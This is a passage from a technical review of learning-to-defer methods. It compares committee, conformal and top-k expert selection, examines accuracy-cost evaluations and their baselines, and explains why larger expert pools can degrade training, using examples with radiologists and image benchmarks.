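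where $W_y(x)$ is the total weight of the experts who chose y, plus the classifier's weight times its own probability for y. The loss is the cross-entropy of these probabilities, to which the operator can add the classifier's own loss. Hemmer and colleagues also train on a combined answer, but their system then asks only one team member. Keswani and colleagues explicitly assume that experts have information the classifier lacks, which is one of the cases where a committee can beat the best single choice.

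This loss does account for shared mistakes. Without the classifier, its ideal weights for the five radiologists are 1 for each of the two independent readers and about 1.35 for the three linked readers combined. The full committee therefore follows the independent readers when they agree and the linked readers when those two disagree, and its accuracy is 86.25%.

To limit the number of experts, the *sparse* version draws k times at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, so it consults at most k different entities. Keswani and colleagues mention taking the k largest weights as an alternative. In the example, the three largest weights belong to the two independent readers and one linked reader, which is the best committee of three. But the deferrer trains with everyone's answers and limits their number only afterwards, so a good committee of size k isn't guaranteed in general.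 The loss counts fees in proportion to the weights, so an expert with a weight of 0.1 adds only a tenth of its fee, although every expert the system consults charges the full fee.

Keswani and colleagues tested the method on about 25,000 tweets, with 20 simulated experts, each less accurate on one of two dialect groups. The classifier alone was right on 89% of tweets, and a random committee of five was right on 84%. The full weighted committee and the sparse version with k = 5 both reached 92%. Both reached 98% when training minimised the loss for whichever dialect group had the higher loss.

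The results with real people were weaker. Keswani and colleagues paid 170 crowd workers to label 1,471 tweets, with about ten workers per tweet. The full committee labelled 85% correctly, compared with 78% for the classifier alone. However, a simple majority vote of all the workers matched the reference labels on about 87%, so there is no sign the learned weights helped. The sparse version needed a k of about 60 just to match the classifier. Each worker had labelled only 50 to 100 tweets, which made it hard to tell good workers from poor ones.

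Learning which experts tend to make mistakes together also requires many cases that several experts have answered. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) objects that Keswani and colleagues' method needs every expert's prediction on every training case. If all n analysts in a fraud team review the same cases, the team can handle only 1/n as many as if they split them. The crowd experiment shows that training can run with missing answers, but it doesn't show what happens if experts mostly see the kinds of cases they are good at. Standard top-k training also needs every expert's prediction on every case.

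### Conformal sets of experts

Verma and colleagues designed their committees for cases where another opinion requires almost no extra resources, such as when a system can message several experts at once. They start from $s_j(x)$, the estimated probability that expert j is right, which comes from their top-1 training. They then apply *conformal inference*, a statistical method for using held-out data to build sets with a guaranteed chance of containing a chosen target. Here the target is the best expert for the input, and the set should miss this expert with probability at most $\alpha$ (an error rate, unrelated to the weight in the cost). The size of the set varies by input and can reach the whole pool.

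The simplest version has three steps:

1. For each held-out input, add up the experts' scores from the highest down until the sum includes every expert who was right.
2. Find the value that a proportion $1-\alpha$ of these sums do not exceed, with a small correction for the limited sample.
3. For a new input, add experts in order of their scores until the running total reaches this value.

When several experts are right on the same input, this procedure produces sets that are much too large. Verma and colleagues therefore also gave a regularised version, which includes every expert whose adjusted score is above a threshold. This version also depends on the same individual scores.

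The conformal sets were tested on CIFAR-10 with ten simulated experts and $\alpha = 0.1$. A majority vote within each set was compared with a vote among the five highest-ranked experts. When only one or two experts knew the class of an image, the five-expert vote was right less than 80% of the time, because the others could outvote them. The conformal sets were right about 90% of the time. With three or more knowledgeable experts, the two methods did equally well, since three votes are enough to win among five. The experiment is good evidence for varying the number of experts consulted, although its experts were either perfect or nearly useless on each class.

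The guarantee covers only whether the set contains the best expert, not how accurate the vote is. If one expert is right 95% of the time, two others are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote of the three is right only 88.9% of the time. The method also doesn't protect against shared mistakes. The three linked radiologists would have the same high score, so any set with one of them would normally contain all three.

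*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) applies conformal inference to the labels instead. If the model can't rule out either pneumonia or a tumour, for example, the method looks at past cases where the true label and the expert's answer were each one of these two. It chooses whom to ask based on each expert's accuracy on those cases. This needs no trained rejector, but it finds a suitable specialist rather than forming a committee.

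The score can also overstate an expert's accuracy. Suppose an expert saw 100 cases of pneumonia or tumour, called 60 of them normal, and was right on 38 of the other 40. The score is 95%, although the expert was right on only 38% of all the cases.

### Combining people with the model

In *Learning to Complement and to Defer to Multiple Users*, presented at the computer-vision conference ECCV in 2024, Zhang, Ai and colleagues describe a model that can answer alone, defer to users, or answer together with them. A selection module chooses among these options and estimates how many users to involve, and a collaboration module makes the joint decision. Training maximises accuracy and minimises the cost of involving users.

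Unlike a top-k system, Zhang and colleagues' system can combine a few users' answers with the model's own prediction even when the model would rank last by cost. They train it on images with possibly wrong labels from several people, whereas top-k deferral needs a known true answer to compute its costs.

*Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues) presents a related method that consults at most one expert per input instead of a larger committee. The model answers alone, defers to one expert, or combines its prediction with that expert's. The operator sets a target share of inputs for the model to handle alone, which controls how often experts are consulted without a separate choice of k.

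### Was top-k deferral the first of its kind?

Some learning-to-defer methods could consult several experts before Montreuil and colleagues introduced what they call the first framework for deferral to the top k experts. Their description of earlier methods as restricted to a single expert is therefore too broad. In 2021, Keswani and colleagues limited committees to k experts and included consultation costs. In 2022, Verma and colleagues formed committees of varying size and noted that Keswani and colleagues' method could choose any combination of the experts and the model. By 2024, Zhang, Ai and colleagues were estimating how many users to involve.

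*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites Montreuil and colleagues for extending deferral to several experts, and lists Keswani and colleagues under selection among multiple experts.

Keswani and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges on their loss, which does not establish consistency. Verma and colleagues' consistency proofs cover only the choice of one expert. Unlike these two methods, Montreuil and colleagues' method provides a single ranking that takes fees into account and has a consistency guarantee for every k. But the guarantee is for a sum of individual costs, while Keswani and colleagues' older loss measures the error of the full committee's answer.

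## Measuring accuracy against cost

The guarantee for top-k deferral covers only a sum of individual costs, so experiments are needed to show whether a committee's answers are worth its fees. Montreuil and colleagues report "superior accuracy–cost trade-offs" in the abstract of their 2026 ICLR paper. They support this with graphs of accuracy against expected budget.

### Drawing and reading the curve

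For a fixed k, the operator runs the trained system on test inputs, measures the accuracy of its final answers and the average fee per input, and plots the two as one point. Repeating this for every k gives a curve. A cardinality function k(x) gives one point for each value of λ, the weight on fees. For tasks that predict a number, the vertical axis shows error instead of accuracy, so lower is better.

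The earlier example of majority votes among A, B, C and the main model gives these points:

| Entities asked | Average fee | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 88% |
| A, B | 0.09 | 88% |
| A, B, C | 0.12 | 94% |
| A, B, C, main model | 0.12 | 93% |

The hospital could get more accurate readings than by asking A and B, at about the same cost, if it tossed a coin for each scan and asked either A alone or all three radiologists. This would cost 0.085 on average and give the right reading 91% of the time. Switching randomly between any two settings can reach every point on the straight line between them, depending on how often each is used.

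A fair test of k(x) therefore compares it with these lines as well as with the points for fixed k. If k(x) had an accuracy of 90% at a budget of 0.085, it would be two percentage points more accurate than k = 2 but less accurate than choosing k by coin toss at the same budget, so it would not have learnt which scans need three readers.

The two ends of the curve need careful interpretation. When k equals the size of the pool, every method selects the same entities, so all the curves meet there. At k = 1, the system spends at most the highest single fee. Comparing top-1 deferral with a committee that costs four times as much shows how much accuracy the extra spending adds, but not which method is more accurate at the same cost.

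### Which baselines the paper ran

| Baseline | What it tests | In the paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 deferral | Whether several answers are better than one | Yes |
| k random entities | Whether the ranking is better than chance | Yes, but not for votes or averages |
| The same k best entities for every input | Whether the rejector can tell inputs apart | No |
| All entities | Whether it is worth choosing at all | Yes in two-stage training, as k = 6 |
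| Oracle | How much room for improvement is left | Only in two-stage training, and not for votes or averages |

Random selection is easy to beat. In the California Housing pool, a system can do so just by avoiding the worst regressor, whose error is more than 2.5 times the best one's. The most important missing baseline is a fixed committee of the k best entities, which would also avoid that regressor. If top-k deferral beat this committee, the gain would have to come from matching experts to inputs, which is the purpose of a rejector.

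For top-1 deferral, Montreuil and colleagues treat earlier methods as the k = 1 case of their own. This is reasonable in two-stage training, because the older loss of the same form trains the same ranking. In one-stage training, however, Mozannar and Sontag's loss differs from the top-k surrogate when there are three or more classes, so running their loss separately would be a stronger test.

An oracle knows the true answers and picks the best set of entities in hindsight. If any entity is right, the oracle can pick that one alone, so it never needs a committee. Its performance is a ceiling that no real system can be expected to reach. According to the caption of one California Housing graph, top-k deferral outperforms the oracle, but according to the text it comes close. If the oracle minimises the error shown in the graph, the caption must be wrong.

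### Two measures that cannot get worse

Besides votes and averages, the paper reports *top-k accuracy*, the share of inputs whose selection set contains the right answer, and, for numerical predictions, the error of the best prediction in the set. Writing $e_j$ for the error of entity j, we have

$$\min_{j \in \Pi_{k+1}(x)} e_j \;\le\; \min_{j \in \Pi_k(x)} e_j$$

because the larger set contains the smaller one. Both measures can therefore only improve or stay the same as k grows, even if the additional experts are useless. Six people who guess independently among ten classes include the right answer 47% of the time, but a vote among them is right only 10% of the time.

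In one-stage training, the free class labels make top-k accuracy even easier to inflate. On CIFAR-10, a system that always selects all ten labels reaches 100% top-k accuracy at a budget of zero without using the image, because its set always contains the right answer.

These measures are appropriate when a reviewer or a test can pick out the right answer from the experts' answers. For example, a senior radiologist might choose between three readings, or a set of tests might check several versions of a computer program. The budget should then include the reviewer's fee or the cost of the tests. Without such a check, the system has to combine the answers by voting or averaging, and adding a weak expert can make the result worse.

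The paper's comparisons with random selection and with the oracle use only these two measures. Its graphs for votes and averages compare k(x), fixed k and top-1 deferral.

### The simulated pools

None of the experiments used human experts. Each two-stage pool had a free main model and five experts with fees from 0.05 down to 0.03. The table shows how the main model and each expert performed alone on the whole validation set. The California figures are what the paper calls root-mean-square error (RMSE), multiplied by 100.

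| Entity | Fee | California Housing, error | SVHN, accuracy | CIFAR-100, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (main model) | 0 | 21.97 | 63.51% | 59.74% |
| 2 | 0.050 | 15.72 | 55.53% | 51.96% |
| 3 | 0.045 | 31.81 | 61.56% | 52.58% |
| 4 | 0.040 | 16.20 | 62.60% | 52.21% |
| 5 | 0.035 | 27.06 | 66.66% | 52.32% |
| 6 | 0.030 | 40.26 | 64.26% | 52.25% |

The California data describe 20,640 areas from the 1990 census, and the task is to predict the median house value in each. Each of the six regressors was trained on one part of the state, with some overlap between parts, to imitate an estate agent with local knowledge. The SVHN entities were small networks, each trained for three epochs on a random 20% of the data. On CIFAR-100, only the main model was a trained network. The five experts were simulated, and each gave the right answer with probability 0.94 on about 55 of the 100 classes and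 guessed at random on the others.

On SVHN, the most expensive expert is the least accurate, and the free main model is better than three of the five paid experts, although Montreuil and colleagues present the fees as reflecting differences in reliability and price. The three most accurate entities also form the cheapest possible set of three, at 0.065 per image, so a fixed committee would have been a strong baseline. A hospital where the best radiologist charges the most faces a harder choice.

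The results are averages over four runs, with error bars of one standard deviation on the graphs. The random baseline is an average over fifty runs. All four runs used the same experts, so the error bars reflect variation in training but not how the results would change with different experts.

### California Housing

The cardinality function k(x) asked an average of 4.77 entities per input and had an error of 6.23 at a budget of 0.156, measured by the best answer in the set. Asking all six entities gave an error of 6.21 at a budget of 0.2, so k(x) saved 22% of the fees and raised the error by only 0.02. However, k = 6 involves no selection, so its error depends only on the pool. A closer comparison would be with k = 5, which costs at least 0.15, but the paper gives no figure for it.

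The plain average is the more useful test because a working system can compute it. With the plain average, k(x) reached an error of 8.53 at a budget of 0.095, compared with 10.08 for fixed k. The paper does not state which value of k gave the 10.08.

The graphs include top-1 deferral without giving its value. With only one entity, the best answer and the average are the same, so the top-1 error has to fit the scales of both graphs, which puts it at about 10 to 11. Choosing one regressor per input therefore cut the error by about a third from the best regressor's 15.72, and choosing committees with k(x) cut it to 8.53. A fixed committee size improved on top-1 by less than one unit, if at all. The graph for averages extends to about 14, which is consistent with the paper's warning that too many entities can make the result worse.

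The paper calls these figures RMSE, but they may be mean squared errors, because its formula averages a loss, such as squared error, without taking a square root. House values are in hundreds of thousands of dollars, so an RMSE of 0.1572 would be an error of about $15,700. If 0.1572 is a mean squared error, its square root corresponds to about $39,600, and the fall from 10.08 to 8.53 would reduce the typical error by 8%, not 15%.

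### SVHN with two-stage training

The gains on SVHN were small. k(x) reached at most 71.56% accuracy with majority voting and 71.59% with weighted voting. That difference is about eight images out of 26,032, though the paper concludes that weighted voting is better. Top-1 deferral, which asks one entity, was right on about 70% of images, judging by the scales of the graphs, so the best committees gained about 1.5 percentage points over it. Top-1 deferral gained about three points over the best single network.

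At one budget, accuracy was 70.81% with k(x) and 70.05% with fixed k. The paper gives this budget as 0.41, which is impossible because consulting all six entities costs only 0.2. The figure is probably a misprint for 0.041, which lies on the graph's axis and fits the text's description of the budget as low.

The votes gained so little because the networks often failed on the same images. If their mistakes were independent, at least one of the six would be right on 99.7% of images. In the graph of top-k accuracy, that share stays below 90% even when the system queries all six. No choice of committee can help on the remaining images, more than one in ten, because all six networks misread them.

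The difference of 0.76 percentage points between k(x) and fixed k should also be interpreted cautiously. With 26,032 test images, an accuracy near 71% has a standard error of about 0.28 points from the choice of images alone. The search for k(x) also covered 17 values of λ, while fixed k had six settings. Unless λ was chosen on separate data, the larger search favors k(x), because the best of 17 noisy results tends to be higher than the best of six.

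The paper's tie-breaking rule may also explain part of the advantage. Fixed k = 2 always spends part of the budget on a second expert whose vote can't change the result, whereas k(x) can avoid committees of two.

### CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 gave the largest gains. The paper reports higher accuracy for k(x) than for fixed k at every budget, but gives no figures in the text. The scales of the graphs suggest accuracy of just over 70% for top-1 deferral and roughly 90% for the best votes. Adding experts did not reduce accuracy.

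Montreuil and colleagues attribute this to the absence of poor experts, since each is right at least 94% of the time on its own classes. But each expert guesses at random on about 45 classes. These guesses do little harm because they are spread over 100 labels. Two guessers choose the same wrong label about 1% of the time, compared with 9% when there are ten labels. Two or three experts who know the class can therefore easily outvote the rest.

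Human experts are unlikely to make mistakes like this. Two radiologists who misread a scan will often choose the same wrong diagnosis because it looks like the right one. The simulation is therefore close to the best case for voting. The SVHN networks are a more realistic test because they learnt from real images and share many mistakes.

### CIFAR-10 and SVHN with one-stage training

The one-stage CIFAR-10 experiment used the pool described earlier, with ten free class labels and six simulated experts who each knew half the classes and were about 52% accurate overall. With majority voting, the cardinality function k(x) reached 95.53% accuracy at a budget of 0.192, while the best fixed k reached 94.7% at 0.199. k(x) therefore made about 16% fewer mistakes on a 3.5% smaller budget. Randomly switching between fixed values of k could not match it, because even the best fixed k was less accurate.

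The paper lists only five fees for the six experts, as does the separate one-stage paper by Montreuil and colleagues. The listed fees add up to 0.2. If the sixth expert was free, the fixed-k result came from asking every expert about almost every image. If its fee was 0.03, asking all six would cost 0.23, and the system left out about one expert per image. In either case, both methods got their best results by consulting most of the experts.

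A simple vote of all six experts might do just as well. There are six experts with five classes each, so on average three experts know each class. Suppose that exactly three know every class, that wrong answers are spread evenly over the other labels, and that a random draw settles ties. The accuracy of the vote is then:

| Experts who know the class and answer correctly | Share of images | Accuracy of the six-way vote |
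|---|---|---|
| All three | 83.1% | 99.6% |
| Two | 15.9% | 78.1% |
| One or none | 1.0% | about 23% |
| All images | 100% | about 95.3% |

This is almost the same as the result for k(x), and the simple vote needs no rejector, cardinality function or classifier. It would be less accurate if some classes had fewer than three knowledgeable experts. The paper did not test this vote of the experts alone, so its results do not show how much the learned selection contributed at high budgets.

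Learned selection matters more at low budgets. A rejector that always found an expert who knew the class would be right 94% of the time for at most 0.05 per image. The committees cost about four times as much, to compensate for a rejector that could not reliably find such an expert. The text reports that accuracy rises above top-1 as k increases, but it does not give the top-1 value.

The one-stage SVHN experiment used six larger networks as experts. Each learnt only three of the ten digits and shared one digit with its neighbour. Their accuracies on all digits ranged from 18.08% to 45.16%, so each was wrong on more than half the images. The paper reports that k(x) did better than fixed k on all three measures, as on CIFAR-10, but again gives no figures in the text. The SVHN graphs stop at k = 5 out of 16 entities, and the CIFAR-10 graphs stop at k = 12.

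### An advantage for k(x)

In the image experiments, the cardinality function used the image encoder from CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text, while the rejector was a small network trained from scratch. Some of the gain over fixed k may therefore come from the better encoder instead of the method. Giving the rejector the same encoder would separate the two effects, and it might also improve top-1 deferral enough to make committees less useful.

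The expected budget doesn't include the resources needed to run this encoder. An earlier version of the paper by Montreuil and colleagues reports that k(x) used about 7 gigabytes of graphics memory on SVHN and CIFAR-100, compared with 2 for fixed k. This overhead hardly matters if the experts are radiologists, but it does if they are small models that need fewer resources than the encoder. On California Housing, the rejector and k(x) used the same type of small network, so the improvement there is better evidence for choosing the number of entities separately for each input.

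### Whether the gains cover the fees

A higher point on the curve may still have a worse total of error and fees. The experiments trained the ranking with $\alpha = 1$, which weights errors and fees equally. If California errors were on the scale of the reported results, k(x) with averaging had an error of 0.085 and fees of 0.095, for a total of 0.180. Top-1 deferral had an error of at most about 0.11 and a fee of at most 0.05, for a total of at most about 0.16, so asking one regressor was better. The committee would be worth its fees only if errors weighed at least 1.8 times as heavily as fees.

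On SVHN, a gain of about 1.5 percentage points over top-1 is worth 0.015 per image at the same exchange rate, half the fee of the cheapest expert. On CIFAR-100, the gain of roughly 20 points is worth about 0.2, as much as the fees of all the experts combined. Consulting several experts therefore makes sense when a mistake does a lot of harm relative to the experts' fees, as with a missed tumour, or when the experts rarely err on the same inputs.

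The gains over fixed k are easier to justify because they don't require a larger budget. On CIFAR-10, k(x) was more accurate with a smaller budget, and on California Housing it had a clearly lower error when the system averaged the predictions. On SVHN, the difference at equal budgets was less than one percentage point.

### Untested conditions

Montreuil and colleagues acknowledge that they used no human experts, and argue that simulations allow more control over fees, specialities and consistency. This is a good reason to begin with simulations, but suitable human data already existed, such as Hemmer and colleagues' chest X-rays and Keswani and colleagues' crowd labels. The weak results with those crowd workers suggest that good results in simulation may not carry over to people.

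The experiments also used only one list of fees, so they do not show whether the ranking still works when the best expert is much more expensive than the others, or when a fee is large compared with a typical error. They did not include the earlier committee methods of Keswani and colleagues or Verma and colleagues, so they do not show whether ranking by individual cost does better than training on the combined answer. Every pool had six experts or fewer, so the results provide little evidence about training with a larger one.

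## Why a larger pool of experts can make training worse

Adding experts can increase a trained system's error, although in theory it can only help or make no difference, because the Bayes-optimal rule can ignore any expert it doesn't need. In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained one-stage systems on ImageNet with 4 to 20 simulated experts on dog breeds. With Verma and colleagues' softmax loss, the error of the whole system rose from 42.7% with 4 experts to 48.0% with 20. With their one-vs-all loss, it rose from 45.8% to 66.6%. Error rose even though both losses are consistent.

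### How the problem appears in validation results

An operator can check for this problem by training the same system with pools of increasing size and testing each version on held-out data. The clearest sign is that the system's error rises as experts are added. Another is that the system is less accurate than a classifier trained without experts.

Adding good experts can reduce the share of inputs the model handles itself. It can also lower the model's own accuracy on the full test set, because the model leaves some inputs to the experts, as in Mozannar and Sontag's argument for joint training. These drops do not by themselves show that training got worse, but they are a concern when the system's error also rises. Liu and colleagues increased the pool from two annotators to eight on MiceBone, a set of microscope images labelled by professional annotators. The share of images the softmax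 system handled itself fell from 61% to 44%, and the system's error rose from 15.2% to 16.7%.

A neglected specialist may not show up in any of these figures. The sign of one is an expert whom the system almost never selects, even on the inputs that expert handles best.

### Shrinking margins in the top-k surrogate

The top-k surrogate of Montreuil and colleagues has a weakness of its own in large pools. With the logistic loss, the ideal share of entity j is its weight $\bar M - \bar\mu_j$ divided by $(N-1)\bar M$. The gap between the ideal shares of two entities is therefore

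$$s_i^* - s_j^* = \frac{\bar\mu_j - \bar\mu_i}{(N-1)\,\bar M}$$

Each new entity increases both N and the sum of costs $\bar M$. Suppose one radiologist has an expected cost of 0.15, another has 0.25, and every other entity in the pool has 0.20:

| Entities in the pool | Gap between the two shares | Gap between the two scores | Extra loss if the two scores are equal | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
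| 4 | 0.0417 | 0.167 | 0.0042 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.0056 | 0.056 | 0.0014 | 41 |
| 50 | 0.0002 | 0.010 | 0.0003 | 1,917 |

The cost difference is 0.10 in every row. With 50 entities, a rejector that does not distinguish between the two radiologists has a loss only 0.0003 above the minimum of about 1,917.

This is a calculation from the formula, not a published finding, and it does not prove that large pools fail. If the training data contained many identical scans, the radiologist with the lower average cost on them would get the higher ideal share in a pool of any size. But a network has to fit its scores to many different scans, so the scores are never exactly right. If the score that should be higher is 0.03 too low and the other is 0.03 too high, their order stays correct with 4 entities but reverses with 10 or 50.

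Generalised cross-entropy widens the margins, but only up to a point. With 50 entities, its parameter q would have to be about 0.94 to restore the score gap of the four-entity pool. That is close to q = 1, where the loss becomes the mean absolute error and does not produce a reliable ranking.

In one-stage training, the class labels count as part of the pool, so it is large before any experts are added. The CIFAR-10 pool has ten labels and six experts, and their costs sum to about 11.9 before fees. In this pool, an expert who knows an image's class has an expected cost of about 0.06 and one who guesses has 0.90, but their ideal scores differ by only about 0.07. This small difference may be one reason that system reached its best accuracy only by consulting most of the experts.

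### The flattening of class probabilities

Liu and colleagues studied the older one-stage losses, which add a separate reward for every expert who is right. Let $q_j(x)$ be the probability that expert j is right on inputs like x, and let $A(x)$ be the sum of these probabilities. For the softmax loss, the ideal shares are

$$s_y^* = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{1 + A(x)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad s_{\perp j}^* = \frac{q_j(x)}{1 + A(x)}$$

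$A(x)$ is at most 1 with one expert but can approach 20 with twenty, which leaves very little of the total for the labels. Suppose two classes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and one expert is right 90% of the time. The ideal label shares are 0.316 and 0.211. If the pool contains four copies of this expert, the label shares fall to 0.130 and 0.087, although the copies add no information. Liu and colleagues argue that the narrower gap makes the right label harder to identify, so the classifier *underfits*, meaning it fails to learn patterns it could represent.

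They trace the problem to not knowing which expert to trust, a question that does not arise with a single expert. If the best expert for each input were known, the loss could reward that expert alone, and $A(x)$ would never exceed 1. Because the best expert is not known in advance, the loss rewards every expert who is right.

Flattening is probably only part of the explanation, because the two label shares keep the ratio 3 to 2, so the difference between their ideal scores is the same with one expert as with four. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* describes a second effect. An example that four experts get right has a total weight of 5 in the loss, one for the label and four for the experts, while an example that they all get wrong has a weight of 1. The examples that the most experts get right therefore have the most influence on the network's training.

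### Why the single-expert remedies do not carry over

Narasimhan and colleagues found underfitting with a single expert. It came from the term that a fee adds to the loss, and later remedies removed this term. Liu and colleagues tested losses without fees, which don't contain the term, so those remedies don't apply to them.

A natural adaptation is to reward only the expert with the highest current score, and only if that expert is right. This loss is discontinuous because a whole term appears or disappears when the top two experts swap places and only one of them is right. The gradient does not capture that change.

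Narasimhan and colleagues' other remedy is to train a rejector over a frozen classifier. This protects the classifier because the second stage can't change it. Liu and colleagues left such methods out of their experiments because those methods need additional training. Their results therefore show that one-stage training needs a new remedy, but not that every older remedy fails.

### Rewarding one correct expert

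The method that Liu and colleagues propose is called PiCCE, for "Pick the Confident and Correct Expert". For each training example, it first finds the experts who were right and then rewards only the one with the highest score:

$$L = -\log s_y(x) - \log s_{\perp j^*}(x), \qquad j^* = \arg\max_{j:\,m_j = y} g_{\perp j}(x)$$

If no expert was right, the second term is zero. The loss is continuous because two correct experts have equal scores when they swap rank. In the ideal label shares, the probability that at least one expert is right replaces $A(x)$. That probability cannot exceed 1, so four copies of an expert leave the label shares at 0.316 and 0.211.

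The table shows the system's percentage error, averaged over three runs. Each simulated dog expert was right on 88% of images of its own five breeds and 75% of images of other dogs, and guessed on all other images.

| Data and number of experts | Softmax | PiCCE with softmax | One-vs-all | PiCCE with one-vs-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 4 | 42.74 | 42.10 | 45.77 | 42.41 |
| ImageNet, 12 | 46.36 | 41.50 | 57.66 | 42.45 |
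| ImageNet, 20 | 48.00 | 41.32 | 66.56 | 42.25 |
| MiceBone, 2 | 15.17 | 15.23 | 14.91 | 14.06 |
| MiceBone, 8 | 16.72 | 13.35 | 16.72 | 13.03 |
| Chaoyang, 2 | 1.32 | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| Chaoyang, 8 | 3.35 | 2.04 | 2.48 | 1.02 |

On ImageNet, PiCCE mainly prevents the harm that adding experts can cause. Going from 4 to 20 experts adds specialists for 80 breeds, or 8% of the classes, and raises the best expert's accuracy on those breeds from 75% to 88%. So the larger pool can raise the system's overall accuracy by about one percentage point at most, and PiCCE with softmax gained 0.8 points.

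MiceBone provides stronger evidence because all eight experts were people. PiCCE performed better on it with the extra annotators. In Chaoyang, a set of colon-tissue images, only the first two experts were real pathologists and the rest were simulated. PiCCE with softmax still got worse on Chaoyang as the pool grew, so it did not remove the problem entirely.

Liu and colleagues prove that PiCCE is consistent for the whole system under a sufficient but not necessary condition on the experts. One expert must be the most accurate, and adding that expert to any group of the others must raise the chance that at least one is right by more than adding anyone else would. Complementary experts can violate this condition. Suppose the system can't tell the scans in a group apart and its classifier is useless on them. Expert A is right on 70% of these scans, B on 60%, and C on exactly the 40% that B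 gets wrong, while A's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. B and C together cover every scan, so if they are ranked first and second, the loss needs to reward only those two. Apart from a constant, the expert part of the loss is 0.67 with B first and 0.81 with A first. A perfectly trained system would therefore defer to B and be ten percentage points less accurate on these scans than if it deferred to A.

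### Five losses and their weaknesses

Montreuil and colleagues compare PiCCE with four other losses. All five give labels and experts competing scores and choose the highest.

| Loss | Weakness with many experts |
|---|---|
| Additive cross-entropy (the softmax loss above) | Examples that many experts get right have too much weight, so redundant experts distort training. |
| PiCCE | Training lowers the score of a correct expert whenever another correct expert has a higher one, which can suppress a rare specialist. |
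| Linear loss of Mao and colleagues | It counts only the total share of the true label and all correct experts, so it does not rank them on a given example. |
| Asymmetric softmax | Errors in the experts' estimates alter the updates to the label scores, and the effect can grow with the pool. |
| One-vs-all | The estimated class probabilities need not add up to 1, so the classifier can look too confident. |

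PiCCE's gradient causes the problem for specialists. Suppose a generalist and a specialist both read a scan correctly, with shares of 0.30 and 0.20. The gradients on their scores are −0.40 and +0.40 respectively, so a training step raises the generalist's score and lowers the specialist's by the same amount. This does no harm on that scan, because both are right, but it does on similar scans that only the specialist can read.

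The linear loss is the choice $\Psi(u) = 1 - u$ described earlier. Its gradient is weak when the network assigns little probability to the correct options, which is when the network most needs correcting.

The asymmetric softmax, a loss by Yuzhou Cao and colleagues, gives the right probabilities at its minimum, but it causes problems during training because each expert's estimate is measured against the label scores. In an example with three classes and four experts, the class gradient should be (0.50, −0.75, 0.25). The experts' errors change it to (0.50, −1.15, −0.15), so training raises the score of the third class, which is a wrong label.

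One-vs-all training has neither of these problems, but it can lead the system to keep an input it should defer. For example, if the three class estimates are 0.77, 0.73 and 0.69, and the best expert's estimate is 0.70, the system keeps the input because 0.77 is higher than 0.70. But a softmax over the same class scores gives the top class a probability of only 0.40, which is below the expert's 0.70, so the system should defer.

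### The decoupled surrogate

The remedy in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* is to stop making labels and experts compete. One softmax estimates the class probabilities $p_y(x)$, and a separate yes-or-no output $u_j(x)$ estimates the probability that expert j is right. With $t_j = 1$ if the expert was right on the example and 0 otherwise, the *decoupled surrogate* is

$$L = -\log p_y(x) - \frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(t_j \log u_j(x) + (1-t_j)\log(1-u_j(x))\Big)$$

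where $\lambda$ is the total weight of the expert terms. At the minimum, every output equals the true probability. The gradient on expert j's score is $\lambda(u_j - t_j)/J$, so a correct expert's score always rises, whoever else is right. Copying every expert leaves the loss unchanged as long as the copies have the same outputs, because the formula averages over experts.

The consistency proof is short. A wrong decision costs at most twice the largest error in any estimated probability, and a standard inequality bounds each of these errors by the square root of the excess loss. If the excess surrogate loss is $\epsilon$, the excess deferral loss is at most

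$$\max\left\{\sqrt{2},\ \sqrt{2J/\lambda}\right\}\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

With 50 experts, the factor is 10 when $\lambda = 1$ and 1.41 when $\lambda = 50$. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the pool's size only if the total expert weight grows with the pool. In a network with shared layers, a larger weight also gives the experts more influence over what those layers learn.

Montreuil and colleagues tested the losses on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts who were largely redundant. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over four runs.

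| Loss | System, 8 experts | System, 32 experts | Classifier, 8 experts | Classifier, 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 91.8 | 91.9 | 90.9 | 90.8 |
| Classifier trained alone | 91.0 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| One-vs-all | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.5 | 84.4 |
| PiCCE | 85.8 | 85.9 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0 | 78.3 | 83.1 | 68.0 |
| Additive cross-entropy | 81.5 | 71.2 | 90.2 | 87.2 |
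| Linear loss | 70.3 | 70.3 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

Only the decoupled system was more accurate than a classifier with no experts, by about one percentage point. With additive cross-entropy and 32 experts, the classifier alone was right on 87.2% of images and the whole system on 71.2%. Most of this drop in accuracy came from deferring when the classifier should have answered, which the underfitting account does not explain. PiCCE was stable as the pool grew, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but its whole system was also less accurate than its classifier alone.

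The synthetic tests produced larger differences. With 24 redundant experts, the decoupled system's excess error was 0.0002, compared with 0.348 for additive cross-entropy and 0.238 for PiCCE. In the test for rare specialists, on samples that several experts got right, the decoupled system chose the specialist 99.4% of the time and PiCCE never did. Each test targets the known weakness of one rival method, so the results show that these failures can happen but not how common they are.

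The decoupled system's advantage was smaller on less artificial data. On CIFAR-10H, which has several human labels per image, it reached 96.2%, while every other loss except the linear one reached 95.3% to 96.0%. Each "expert" was a position in a list of responses, and different people could fill the same position on different images, so the system could not learn any one person's strengths. On Covertype, a forest-cover dataset with five models as experts, deferring slightly lowered even the decoupled system's accuracy, from 94.1% with its classifier alone to 93.4%.

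### One-stage, two-stage and larger k

Liu and colleagues tested only one-stage training, which also accounts for most of the results in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates*. In two-stage training, a larger pool can't damage the main model, but it can still impair the rejector. The CIFAR-10H experiment is an intermediate case because it trained only the final layer on top of a frozen network. The classifier's accuracy there stayed near 89% with every loss except the linear one.

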